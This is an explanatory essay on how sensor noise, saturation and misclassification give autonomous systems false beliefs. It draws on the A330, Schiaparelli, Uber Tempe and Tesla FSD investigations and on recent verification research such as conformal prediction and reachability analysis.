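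On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth when its nose dropped abruptly. The drop threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), it injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew.

Three units on this aircraft each supplied an angle of attack, and the flight control computers normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two values differed too much from the median of all three, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted for more than a second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight.

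This method coped with a sudden lasting jump, a steady runaway and a single spike. But at the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted one new sample from the first two units without comparing it with the third, so a second spike at exactly that moment could be accepted.

At 04:40:26 UTC, the first unit began to send spikes, probably because its processor was labelling the value of one quantity as another. Two minutes later, two spikes occurred 1.2 seconds apart, and neither lasted long enough for the computers to reject the unit. The manufacturer reproduced the recorded movements in a simulation in which the second spike was 50.6° and the true angle was 2.3°. The average of the two is about 26°, and the computers used that value for about 400 milliseconds.

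Two protective functions responded to the apparent danger of a stall by pitching the aircraft down. One moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 4° and the other by 6°. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's control stick had no effect on pitch. The aircraft reached 8.4° nose-down and lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. A second, weaker drop followed at 04:45:08.

The ATSB found that the commands were consistent with the system's operating logic. Lowering the nose would have been a reasonable response to a real angle of 26°, so here too the premise that the system's beliefs were true failed.

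ATSB distinguished the unit's failure from the algorithm's limitation. The unit's failure mode had occurred three times in more than 128 million hours of operation. In more than 28 million flight hours, the algorithm had caused an unwanted dive only on this flight. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations during development had missed the limitation. In a separate safety notice, ATSB (2011) recorded that Airbus had redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any one unit would not affect it.

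### Schiaparelli: saturation

Schiaparelli, a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars, crashed on 19 October 2016. ESA's inquiry report, *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), traced the crash to how the lander's software handled a reading at the limit of its motion sensor.

The parachute began to deploy at 14:45:23 UTC, and the lander swung beneath it faster than the sensor could measure. The sensor reported its maximum rate of rotation and set a flag to indicate saturation. The software tracked which way the lander was pointing by adding up the rotation over time. While the flag was set, the software used the maximum rate as if the lander were turning steadily, but the lander was swinging back and forth. This caused an error of about 165°, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

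The radar later measured the distance to the ground correctly. The software converted this distance into an altitude by multiplying it by the cosine of the lander's supposed angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165° is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres, for example, would become an altitude of −3.9 kilometres.

The software compared the radar with the motion sensor, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. The designers had considered only radar faults as a reason for such a disagreement. They had also reasoned that the lander could not land without the radar, so after the time limit the software used the radar data anyway, without checking whether the estimated angle was wrong.

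At 14:46:49 the lander released its parachute and back shell. Its thrusters started two seconds later but stopped after three seconds, because the software calculated that the lander was below ground. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the thrusters were planned to fire for 30 seconds, and the lander also switched on its ground systems as if it had landed. The lander was still about 3.7 kilometres up, and it fell freely until it hit the surface at 14:47:28, at about 150 metres per second.

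Of the three accidents, this is the clearest case of bad design. The inquiry found no sign that the motion sensor had malfunctioned and concluded that saturation should be expected in those conditions. The team's parachute model had predicted much gentler movement. The software worked as specified, but its belief about the lander's angle was false, so the true-beliefs premise failed even though no sensor had broken.

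Tolker-Nielsen concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had stayed up for only 15 milliseconds, as the project team believed it would. Nobody had measured the duration when the team accepted the sensor. At an illustrative rate of 150° per second, 15 milliseconds adds about 2° to the calculated angle, whereas 1.1 seconds adds 165°. The report also recommended simple checks, such as rejecting a negative altitude.

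### Separating bad sensing from bad design

One way to separate the two is to ask whether a different program could have done better with the same readings. In all three cases, other data on board contradicted the false value. The 737 had its right-hand sensor, and the A330 had two healthy units. Schiaparelli's radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if the lander had been upside down. Better sensors would have prevented the two aircraft accidents, but better use of the available data might have too.

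Static checks can find some design errors of this kind. For the A330, engineers could have specified that one faulty unit must never cause a nose-down command while the other two agree on a normal angle. They would first have had to think of this requirement, but it concerns only the computers' inputs and outputs. A model checker that allowed the faulty unit to send any value at any time would have covered two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, if the model represented time finely enough.

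The original MCAS could not have met a requirement like this. It took the angle of attack from one source and did not check it against another, so under the same flight conditions a false reading of 18° produced the same command as a true one.

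## Noise and misinterpretation in working sensors

A sensor that meets its specification can still leave the agent with a false belief, because its readings contain noise (random variation that the specification allows) and because software can misinterpret them.

Suppose a manufacturer specifies that a distance sensor's readings scatter by about 2 metres around the true value. If the true gap is 28 metres and the sensor reports 31, the extra 3 metres are noise. If the abstraction step then reports that the gap exceeds 30 metres, it has misinterpreted the reading. If it had allowed for the scatter and withheld that statement, the noise would not have led to a false belief. The Thule alarm was also a misinterpretation. A sensor that always read 5 metres too high would instead have a fault.

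A mechanic can replace a faulty sensor, but replacing a noisy sensor with an identical one won't reduce the noise. Developers have to buy a more precise sensor or allow for the noise in the software.

### How the abstraction step discards uncertainty

The abstraction code that Dennis and colleagues published for their cruise control compares the speed reading with the limit to determine whether the statement "at speed limit" is true. It passes only the result to the agent, which receives no information about how close the comparison was or how far the reading might be from the true speed. If the limit is 30 metres per second, readings of 30.1 and 40 produce the same belief, while readings of 29.9 and 30.1 produce opposite ones.

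The code adds and withdraws the statement at the same threshold, so when the car is travelling at almost exactly the limit, noise can make the agent gain and lose the belief repeatedly. The agent would then switch between holding its speed and accelerating. Engineers often prevent this by using two thresholds. For example, the code could add the statement above 30 metres per second and withdraw it only below 29, so that noise of a few tenths would seldom change the belief.

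A second version of the cruise control can change lanes. Its abstraction step adds the belief "car ahead in lane" when the distance reading falls below 200 yards (183 metres) and removes it when the reading rises above that. If the agent is keeping left when this belief appears, it prepares to overtake. A single reading of 199 yards for a car 205 yards ahead could therefore start the manoeuvre early. Dennis and colleagues proved, however, that the agent would move right only if it believed that lane was safe.

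In the tests by Dennis and colleagues, a simulation checked the distance condition for "safe" and passed the result to the abstraction step. A real car would have to calculate it from noisy measurements, and some errors grow in the calculation. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needed 90 metres to stop. If its speed sensor reads 31, the calculated distance is 96.1 metres, so an error of 1 metre per second in the speed adds about 6 metres to the distance.

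Dinh and Holvoet, in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, included the abstraction step in the model checking. In their example of a drone that inspects pylons, they describe each conversion from numbers to beliefs as a small state machine, such as a battery that is "ok", "low" or "critical" depending on two thresholds. The model checker examines these machines together with the drone's decisions, and developers can state their assumptions about the numbers instead of the beliefs.

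This can expose a badly chosen threshold, but the decisions still depend on firm statements. One of the machines counts an inspection point as visited when the drone's distance from it is zero. That works in a model that rounds distances to whole numbers. If the real software applied the same test to noisy readings in centimetres, a drone hovering at the right place could wait a long time for a reading of exactly zero.

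### How often noise produces a false "safe"

If developers know how a sensor's errors are distributed, they can calculate how often a threshold will produce a false belief. Suppose the gap to the car in front must be at least 30 metres but is really 28. The sensor's errors follow a normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 metres, so about 68% of them are within 2 metres and 95% within 4.

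If the abstraction step reports "safe" for any reading of 30 metres or more, a reading has to be at least 2 metres too high to cause a false "safe". That is one standard deviation, and the probability is

P(Z ≥ (30 − 28) / 2) = P(Z ≥ 1) ≈ 15.9%

where Z is the error measured in standard deviations. Nearly one reading in six would give the wrong answer. Below the speed limit, the cruise-control agent would keep alternating between accelerating and braking.

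Developers can add a margin by requiring a reading of at least 34 metres. Only an error of at least three standard deviations would then produce a false "safe" statement, and errors that large happen 0.135% of the time. But a sensor that gives ten readings a second gives 36,000 an hour, so the agent would still receive about 49 false "safe" statements for every hour spent at that gap.

Whether 49 is too many depends on how the agent uses the belief. If the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second, it gains only 0.2 metres per second before the next reading corrects the mistake. But if the belief triggers an irreversible action, as when Schiaparelli released its parachute, a single false statement could cause disaster.

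Another precaution is to require three consecutive readings of at least 34 metres. If the errors are independent, the probability that three given readings all pass is 0.00135³, or about 2.5 in a billion. At ten readings a second, this would happen about once in 11,000 hours at that gap.

"Safe" now arrives at least 0.2 seconds after the first sufficient reading, and later if a low reading restarts the count. Here the delay only makes the car slower to accelerate. If developers also required three low readings before withdrawing "safe", the agent would keep a false belief for longer. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the gap would shrink by another 2 metres in the extra 0.2 seconds.

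### When errors repeat

The figure of 2.5 in a billion is correct only if successive errors are independent. Real errors often last longer than a tenth of a second, and spray from a lorry, for example, may affect a whole series of readings. Some sensors also smooth their output by averaging recent measurements, so successive readings share much of the same data.

In the worst case, the error stays constant for the whole 0.2 seconds. The second and third readings then repeat the first, and the probability returns to 0.135%, more than half a million times the calculated figure. Even with a moderate connection, where each false reading has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the probability is 0.00135 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.034%. That gives 12 false "safe" statements an hour instead of one in 11,000 hours.

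Two sensors can have the same standard deviation even if one produces errors that last much longer, so engineers cannot detect this problem from the standard deviation alone. They can measure how long errors last by recording readings at known distances in realistic conditions. They could then space the three readings further apart, though this would add delay.

A constant offset also invalidates the calculation. If the sensor reads 5 metres too high, its readings at a true gap of 28 metres centre on 33. The 34-metre threshold is then only half a standard deviation above that centre, and a single reading passes about 31% of the time. Three in a row pass 2.9% of the time, which produces more than a thousand false "safe" statements an hour.

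Averaging can make an offset more harmful. The average of three independent readings has a standard deviation of about 1.15 metres, so developers could lower the threshold to 31.5 metres and still get a false "safe" only 0.12% of the time. But with the offset, this rule fails about 90% of the time, because averaging reduces the noise and leaves the offset unchanged. The table compares the four rules, assuming independent noise.

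| Rule for reporting "safe" | False "safe" at 28 m | Correct "safe" at 36 m | False "safe" at 28 m with 5 m offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of at least 30 m | 15.9% | 99.9% | 93% |
| One reading of at least 34 m | 0.135% | 84% | 31% |
| Three in a row of at least 34 m | 2.5 in a billion | 60% | 2.9% |
| Average of three at least 31.5 m | 0.12% | over 99.9% | 90% |

The bell curve is also an assumption. If one reading in a hundred comes from a vehicle further ahead instead of the one directly in front, the 34-metre rule gives a false "safe" about 1.1% of the time, however small the ordinary scatter is. Very low probabilities are especially hard to confirm by testing. Engineers would expect to record readings at a gap of 28 metres continuously for more than a year before observing one of the 2.5-in-a-billion events.

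The model checker assigns no probabilities to the inputs it tries, so it treats a belief that is wrong 16% of the time the same as one that is wrong 2.5 times in a billion.

### Wrong labels and missed objects

Many autonomous vehicles identify objects with image classifiers trained on large sets of labelled examples. A classifier can give an object the wrong label or miss it. A standard deviation cannot describe these errors, because "bicycle" is not a measurable distance from "vehicle". Their frequency also depends on the scene. A classifier may recognise almost every pedestrian in daylight and miss many who are wearing dark clothes at night. Successive images usually show nearly the same scene, so a mistake in one is likely to recur in the next, and requiring them to agree may help little.

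A missed object can also create a belief that should be absent. Suppose the abstraction step calculates "safe" from the distance to the nearest detected car. If the classifier misses the only car ahead, the road appears empty and the agent receives "safe". Requiring "safe" to be present protects the cruise control when a sensor sends nothing, but not when the camera still sends pictures and the classifier misses a car in them. In the lane-changing code, if the distance reading for the car ahead disappears, the abstraction step withdraws "car ahead in lane", just as it would if the car had driven away.

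To measure label errors, engineers run the classifier on images that people have already labelled and count the results in a table, which they call a confusion matrix. Here is one with invented figures:

| True content | Reported pedestrian | Reported bicycle | Reported vehicle | Reported other | Nothing reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 920 | 30 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Bicycle | 40 | 900 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
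| Vehicle | 2 | 8 | 970 | 15 | 5 |
| Empty road | 10 | 5 | 20 | 15 | 9,950 |

Each row shows how the classifier handled one kind of scene. Of 1,000 pedestrians, it labelled 920 correctly, gave 60 a wrong label and missed 20. Each column shows how reliable one kind of report is. The classifier reported a pedestrian 972 times and was right in 920 of those cases, or about 95%.

The second calculation, unlike the first, depends on how often each kind of scene occurs. If the test included a hundred times as many images of empty road, with the same error rate, the classifier would report 1,000 pedestrians who were not there. Only 47% of its pedestrian reports would then be correct, although it would recognise real pedestrians just as well as before.

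Totals can also hide how errors depend on the scene. Suppose 900 of the pedestrians appeared in daylight, where the classifier missed 5, and 100 appeared at night, where it missed 15. The overall rate of missed pedestrians is 2%, but the rate at night is 15%. The chance of missing a night-time pedestrian in all ten of ten successive images would be about six in a billion if misses were independent, but it could be close to 15% if they share a cause, such as the person's dark coat.

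### The Tempe crash

Such a table counts images one at a time, so it does not show how the label for a single object changes as a car approaches. Such changes mattered in a fatal crash on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system controlled the car, with a human operator in the driver's seat.

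The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The system reported no sensor failures during the trip. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
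|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

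The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her a pedestrian. Whenever her label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It therefore often treated her as stationary, although her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road.

When a label did last, the prediction was still wrong because the software generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along it. The software could have predicted a crossing from a pedestrian's measured movement, but only if it had kept the label "pedestrian", and its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

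At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres from the point of collision and travelling at 20 metres per second. The system limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and the rate of increase in deceleration to 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres. But the system did not recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, when only about 22 metres remained.

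The system then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. It did not alert the operator when the pause began. Uber had added the pause because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. Like the rule requiring three distance readings, the pause reduced false alarms but delayed the response to a real hazard. The car travelled nearly 19 metres during that second. The system then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake at its maximum just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

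The NTSB judged the probable cause to be the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed contributing factors including Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its poor supervision of operators, and the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes.

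A table of label errors would include a pedestrian labelled "bicycle" whether or not the mistake affected the car's behaviour. If the software had predicted the pedestrian's path from her movement alone, the mistake might have done no harm. Developers therefore also need to examine how the rest of the system uses each wrong label.

### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

In glare or fog, a camera may work as specified and still produce an image with too little information for software to recognise a car. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has been investigating how Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), performs in these conditions. Drivers using FSD (Supervised) must watch the road and be ready to take over.

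Tesla began removing radar from its system in mid-2021 and now relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead. It also introduced software that is supposed to recognise when poor visibility has degraded the system's performance and alert the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation in October 2024 after reports of four crashes. It had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time it finished that stage on 18 March 2026.

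NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its vision, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA believes limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

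The agency then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that typically precedes a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA (2026) said it would assess whether the system can detect degraded performance and alert drivers in time for them to respond.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked for the counts in a label-error table for two versions of the warning software. The table compares the true condition with the reported condition, each either "degraded" or "not degraded". A false positive is a needless warning, and a false negative leaves the driver unaware that the system cannot see properly. NHTSA also asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training and test data contained, since good overall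 results could hide poor ones in these conditions.

The agency also asked for the threshold at which the software reports a problem, and whether changes meant to reduce needless braking had caused it to miss more real hazards. It asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Tesla's reply was due by 12 August 2026. The July letter still described the failure to detect and warn as an "alleged defect", and the investigation was open then.

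## Including sensor error in the proof

A natural response to these problems is to replace the assumption that the agent's beliefs are true with a weaker one about its sensors, such as a limit on their errors. The proof must then hold for every reading the sensors could give within that limit.

### A limit on the error

Suppose again that the gap to the car in front must be at least 30 metres, and that a reading is never wrong by more than 4 metres. If the abstraction step reports "safe" only for readings of 34 metres or more, then whenever the agent receives "safe",

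gap ≥ reading − 4 ≥ 34 − 4 = 30

Dennis and colleagues had to assume that the agent's beliefs were true. That now follows from a premise about the sensor and one line of arithmetic, and the model-checked result about the agent's choices is unchanged. However, the car is more cautious, because it is guaranteed to receive "safe" only when the true gap is 38 metres or more.

If the condition depends on several measurements, designers have to allow for the worst combination of errors. In the earlier example of two cars at 30 metres per second, the gap had to exceed 55 metres. If each speed reading can be wrong by 1 metre per second, the follower may be doing 31 and the leader 29. Their stopping distances are then 96.1 and 42.05 metres, and with the same reaction allowance of 10 metres, the true gap must exceed about 64 metres. Because the gap reading can also be wrong by 4 metres, the measured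 gap must exceed about 68 metres.

The assumption that the error never exceeds a limit is hard to justify. Normally distributed noise, like that of the earlier distance sensor, has no largest value. For a camera and a neural network, nobody can work out a limit from the design, so researchers estimate one from test data.

### Following every state the car could reach

The arithmetic above covers a single moment. The car then moves, and its movement affects the next reading. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, describe this loop with three equations:

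- y_k = g(x_k) + v_k
- u_k = h(y_k)
- x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)

Here x_k is the true state at step k, such as the car's position and speed, and g picks out the quantity the sensor is supposed to measure. The reading y_k is that quantity plus an error v_k, which includes all the complicated effects of the camera and the neural network. The decision rule h turns the reading into a command u_k, and f describes how the car moves in response.

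Given a limit on v_k, a tool can do reachability analysis. It starts with the set of possible initial states, calculates every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats this for as many steps as needed. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that number of steps.

Suppose a car approaches a stopped lorry at 2 metres per step. It brakes at the first distance reading below 34 metres, and each reading is wrong by at most 4 metres. The initial gap is between 40 and 41 metres.

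1. After one step the gap is 38 to 39 metres. The reading is at least 34, so the car cannot brake yet.
2. After two steps the gap is 36 to 37 metres and the reading can be anything from 32 to 41. The car may brake or carry on, and the tool has to follow both branches.
3. The same is true at 34 to 35 metres, at 32 to 33 and at 30 to 31.
4. At 28 to 29 metres, every possible reading is below 34. If the car has not braked before, it brakes now.

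The analysis proves that the car starts braking at least 28 metres from the lorry. The gap was at least 30 metres when the car last took a reading of 34 or more, but it shrank by 2 metres before the next reading. If the car needs 29 metres to stop, it can hit the lorry.

In realistic systems the sets have awkward shapes, so the tool encloses each one in a simpler, slightly larger shape. This never hides a danger, but the excess builds up from step to step. After enough steps, the enclosure may overlap the unsafe region even though the system could never get there, and the proof then fails. This happens sooner if the limit on sensor error is loose.

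### Probabilities from a table of label errors

A wrong label has no magnitude that a proof could bound, so researchers use a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely a property is to fail. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) shows how to derive the probabilities the checker needs from a table of label errors. Its example is a car driving near a pedestrian who is on the pavement.

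*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera image. The researchers ran it on 11,108 images and sorted the headings into three classes, 0, 1 and 2. When the true class was 0, the network reported class 0 in 4,748 images, class 1 in 2,139 and class 2 in 148. Dividing these counts by their total, 7,035, gives probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021.

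These probabilities replace the camera and the network. Whenever the aircraft's true heading is in class 0, the model randomly selects a reported class using those probabilities. The controller steers according to the report, the aircraft moves, and the process repeats. The model checker calculates the probability that the aircraft ever strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

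A result of "safe with probability 0.99" means that, on average, 99 out of 100 runs of the model avoid failure. This applies to the real aircraft only if the images its camera takes in service come from the same mix as the test images. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this assumption and describe relaxing it as a challenging task for future research.

The model also treats successive errors as independent, so it can underestimate how often mistakes persist. TaxiNet misclassified 37.7% of class 2 images as class 0, so under the model, an aircraft that stays in class 2 has only a 5.4% chance of three such errors in a row.

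Another weakness is that the table comes from a limited number of images. TaxiNet never mistook class 1 for class 2 in 2,101 attempts, so the model assigns this mistake a probability of zero. But if the true rate were 0.14%, a sample of that size would contain no examples about one time in twenty. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also calculated confidence intervals for their results.

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) replace each probability in the model with an interval, and the model checker uses the worst value within it. They also account for differences between situations that a table groups together. Suppose a detector misses 2% of cars at 20 metres and 8% at 40 metres, and the table gives a single figure of 5% for everything in between. As a car approaches from 40 metres, the miss rate is highest at the start,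 when early braking would help most. Cleaveland and colleagues estimate how the rate changes within each distance range and widen the interval to cover that change.

They proved that, with high probability, the resulting model does not overestimate the real system's safety. In simulated tests of automatic emergency braking, some of which used the object detector YOLO11, its safety estimates were cautious, unlike those of simpler models.

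### Moving to a new environment

Intervals estimated from data add a second probability to the result. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) states its guarantee as "safe with probability p, at confidence q". Here p is the probability that a run of the system is safe. If the researchers repeated the whole data collection many times, at least a fraction q of the data sets would give intervals that contain the true error rates, and for those data sets the claim about p would be correct.

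They then check whether the intervals still apply in a new environment. They collect new readings there, again with known true states, and use them to work out which error rates are plausible in each state. They draw many sets of plausible rates at random and calculate what share falls inside the old intervals. If the share is high, the old proof probably still applies. They use the median share over all the states as the score for the whole system.

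One test system was a simulated agent that had to reach a point on a map using noisy estimates of the point's location. The model guaranteed success in at least 58% of runs. This was cautious, since the agent succeeded in every run across four sets in the unchanged environment. Those sets had scores between 65% and 78%. Peper and colleagues also created ten environments in which the estimates had a constant offset. The success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the score was zero in all ten.

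These were large changes. Peper and colleagues left out smaller offsets because they were not certain whether those environments lay outside the model, so the results don't show how well the score detects a slight change. The median could also hide a problem that affects fewer than half of the states.

Their other test was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimated the car's position from noisy images. The model guaranteed a 0.9991 probability of reaching the top, but for a car that started near the top at full speed. Peper and colleagues name scale as the method's main limitation. Even this two-variable problem needed 1,008 cells and about 23,000 transitions.

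### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to get an error limit from test data without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. For the distance sensor, it works like this:

1. Engineers take 999 readings at known distances and calculate the size of each error.
2. They sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. They use the 990th smallest as the limit. Suppose it is 4.6 metres.
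4. A new error from the same conditions is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 possible places in this order. It exceeds the limit only if it lands in one of the last ten, and the chance of that is 1%.

The new error is therefore within 4.6 metres with at least 99% probability, and the abstraction step can require a reading of 34.6 metres. In general, with N test errors and a permitted failure rate α, the limit is the error at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The 99% is an average over all the test sets the engineers might have collected. For one set of 999, the true probability typically differs from 99% by about 0.3 percentage points.

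The argument in step 4 requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning every order of the 1,000 errors is equally likely. If engineers took the 999 old readings on dry days and the new one on a foggy day, the new error is more likely than the others to be at the top of the list.

A car takes many readings, and the chances of failure can add up. If each of 50 readings has a 1% chance of exceeding the limit, the chance that at least one does may be as high as 50%. To keep the total at 1%, the engineers could allow only 0.02% per reading. With 999 test errors, the formula would then set the limit at the 1,000th smallest, which does not exist. The engineers would need at least 4,999 test errors, and with exactly that number the limit would be the largest of those errors.

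Engineers can get a better limit on sensor error by treating each run, rather than each step, as a single observation. They record 999 runs of 50 steps, note the largest error in each, and use the 990th smallest of these as the limit. The error in a new run then stays within that limit at every step with a probability of at least 99%, even if the errors within a run depend on one another. But if the sensor performs badly in one place, the errors there set the limit for the entire run.

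### Why limits that depend on the state are tighter

Geng and colleagues avoid this by dividing the states into regions and calculating a limit on the sensor error for each. Suppose a distance sensor is wrong by up to 6 metres when the gap is over 50 metres, but by only 1 metre when it is shorter. A single limit would have to be 6 metres everywhere. With two regions, the proof can use 1 metre at close range, where the car has to decide whether to brake. If each limit has a 0.5% chance of failing during a run, both hold for the whole run with at least 99% probability. A search program chooses where to put the boundaries and how to divide the permitted failure rate between the regions.

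They tested the method on 90 steps of Mountain Car with blurred images, and on 50 steps of a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar to steer round a corner. For each, they generated 4,000 runs, using half to set the limits and half to test them. The target was for 95% of runs to stay within the limits. They compared the method with an existing one whose limits depend on the time since the start of the run rather than on the state. The table gives the version of each method that produced the smallest reachable sets.

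| System | Limits depend on | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within limits | Hours of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | State (7 regions) | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 |
| Mountain Car | Time | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 |
| Racing car | State (9 regions) | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 |
| Racing car | Time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 |

For Mountain Car, the sets were 21% smaller but took five times as long to compute. With only two regions, however, the sets were much larger than with time-based limits. For the racing car, the total area was almost the same. The more useful gain was in the guaranteed minimum distance from the wall, which rose from 19.82 to 20.95 centimetres.

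Geng and colleagues describe the blur as a realistic change in conditions. The blur was new to the neural network, but the runs used to set the limits contained the same blur as the test runs. The experiment therefore shows that engineers can measure new limits for degraded images, but not that old limits hold after a change nobody measured.

### Acting on every state that fits the reading

If a sensor's error is at most 4 metres, a reading of 34 metres means the true gap could be anywhere from 30 to 38 metres. A car designed to be cautious acts as if the gap were 30 metres. Researchers have applied the same idea to neural networks, whose errors are harder to describe.

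In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) add a neural network that infers, from each sensor reading, a set of possible true states. The controller then acts on the riskiest state in the set, for example the one with the shortest gap to the car ahead. They proved that this keeps the car safe if the true state is always in the set and if a command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. They tested the method on a camera-based adaptive cruise control that also kept the car in its lane.

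They ran 54 scenarios in a driving simulator, combining three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect information about the surroundings, the car was safe in all 54. With the real perception software, it was safe in nine, all in clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and the car took on average 2.8% longer to finish than with perfect information.

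In the remaining 12 scenarios, the car still crashed or left its lane. Miao and colleagues found in the logs that the true state had sometimes been outside the inferred set. The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the set contains the true state, and on separate test data the set did so 91.2% of the time.

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) use conformal prediction to produce the set of possible states. Their network outputs every state it cannot rule out at a chosen confidence level, and a program called a shield permits an action only if it is safe enough in all of them. If the gap could be either 25 or 35 metres, the shield permits acceleration only if it is safe enough at 25 metres.

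They tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot standing in for an aircraft on a taxiway. The robot had 15 possible states and could go left, right or straight on. They trained and tested its perception on 5,500 simulated images, and used a model checker to calculate what would happen over up to 30 steps. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. But it also made the sets larger, so the robot got stuck more often because no action was safe for every state in the set. At the 95% level, the robot completed its run more often than one with an ordinary shield, which relies on a single estimate. At the higher levels, it completed fewer runs because it got stuck more often.

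Scarbro and colleagues proved a limit on the failure rate of a robot with perfect perception, provided it starts in a safe state and never gets stuck. If every permitted action satisfies a risk threshold λ, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With their strictest threshold, λ = 0.1, the limit over 30 steps is 96%, which is a weak guarantee.

They have no such theorem for imperfect perception. The confidence level applies to states like those in the test data, but the shield changes the robot's actions and therefore the states it visits. They suggest collecting new data with the shield in place, recalculating the sets and repeating the process. They leave the question of whether this would establish the guarantee to future work.

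### Learned models of what a camera would see

All of these methods reduce the camera to a set of error figures. Another approach is to train a neural network to generate the image the camera would produce in a given state. A verification tool can analyse this network in place of the camera, so researchers can verify the whole loop of generated image, perception, decision and motion.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. The paper divides the starting conditions, which cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. For each cell, the procedure first simulates many examples to look for a crash. If it finds none, it tries to prove that no start in the cell leads to a crash, whatever image the stand-in might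 produce.

With an existing stand-in for a greyscale camera, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found crashes in the other 3,464, using 1,043 hours on graphics processors. The best earlier method left 3,868 cells undecided. Many of the crashes would happen whatever the camera showed. The modelled car can slow by at most 7.9 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. In nearly a third of the grid, the car starts too close for even full braking to prevent a crash.

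For colour images, they trained a new stand-in whose inputs are the state and a few physical conditions, such as lighting. After 550 hours, they had proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498. Another 1,825 cells were undecided, including 1,822 they had not yet analysed. They also used a simpler perception network than the one published with the test problem, because the original takes much more computation to verify.

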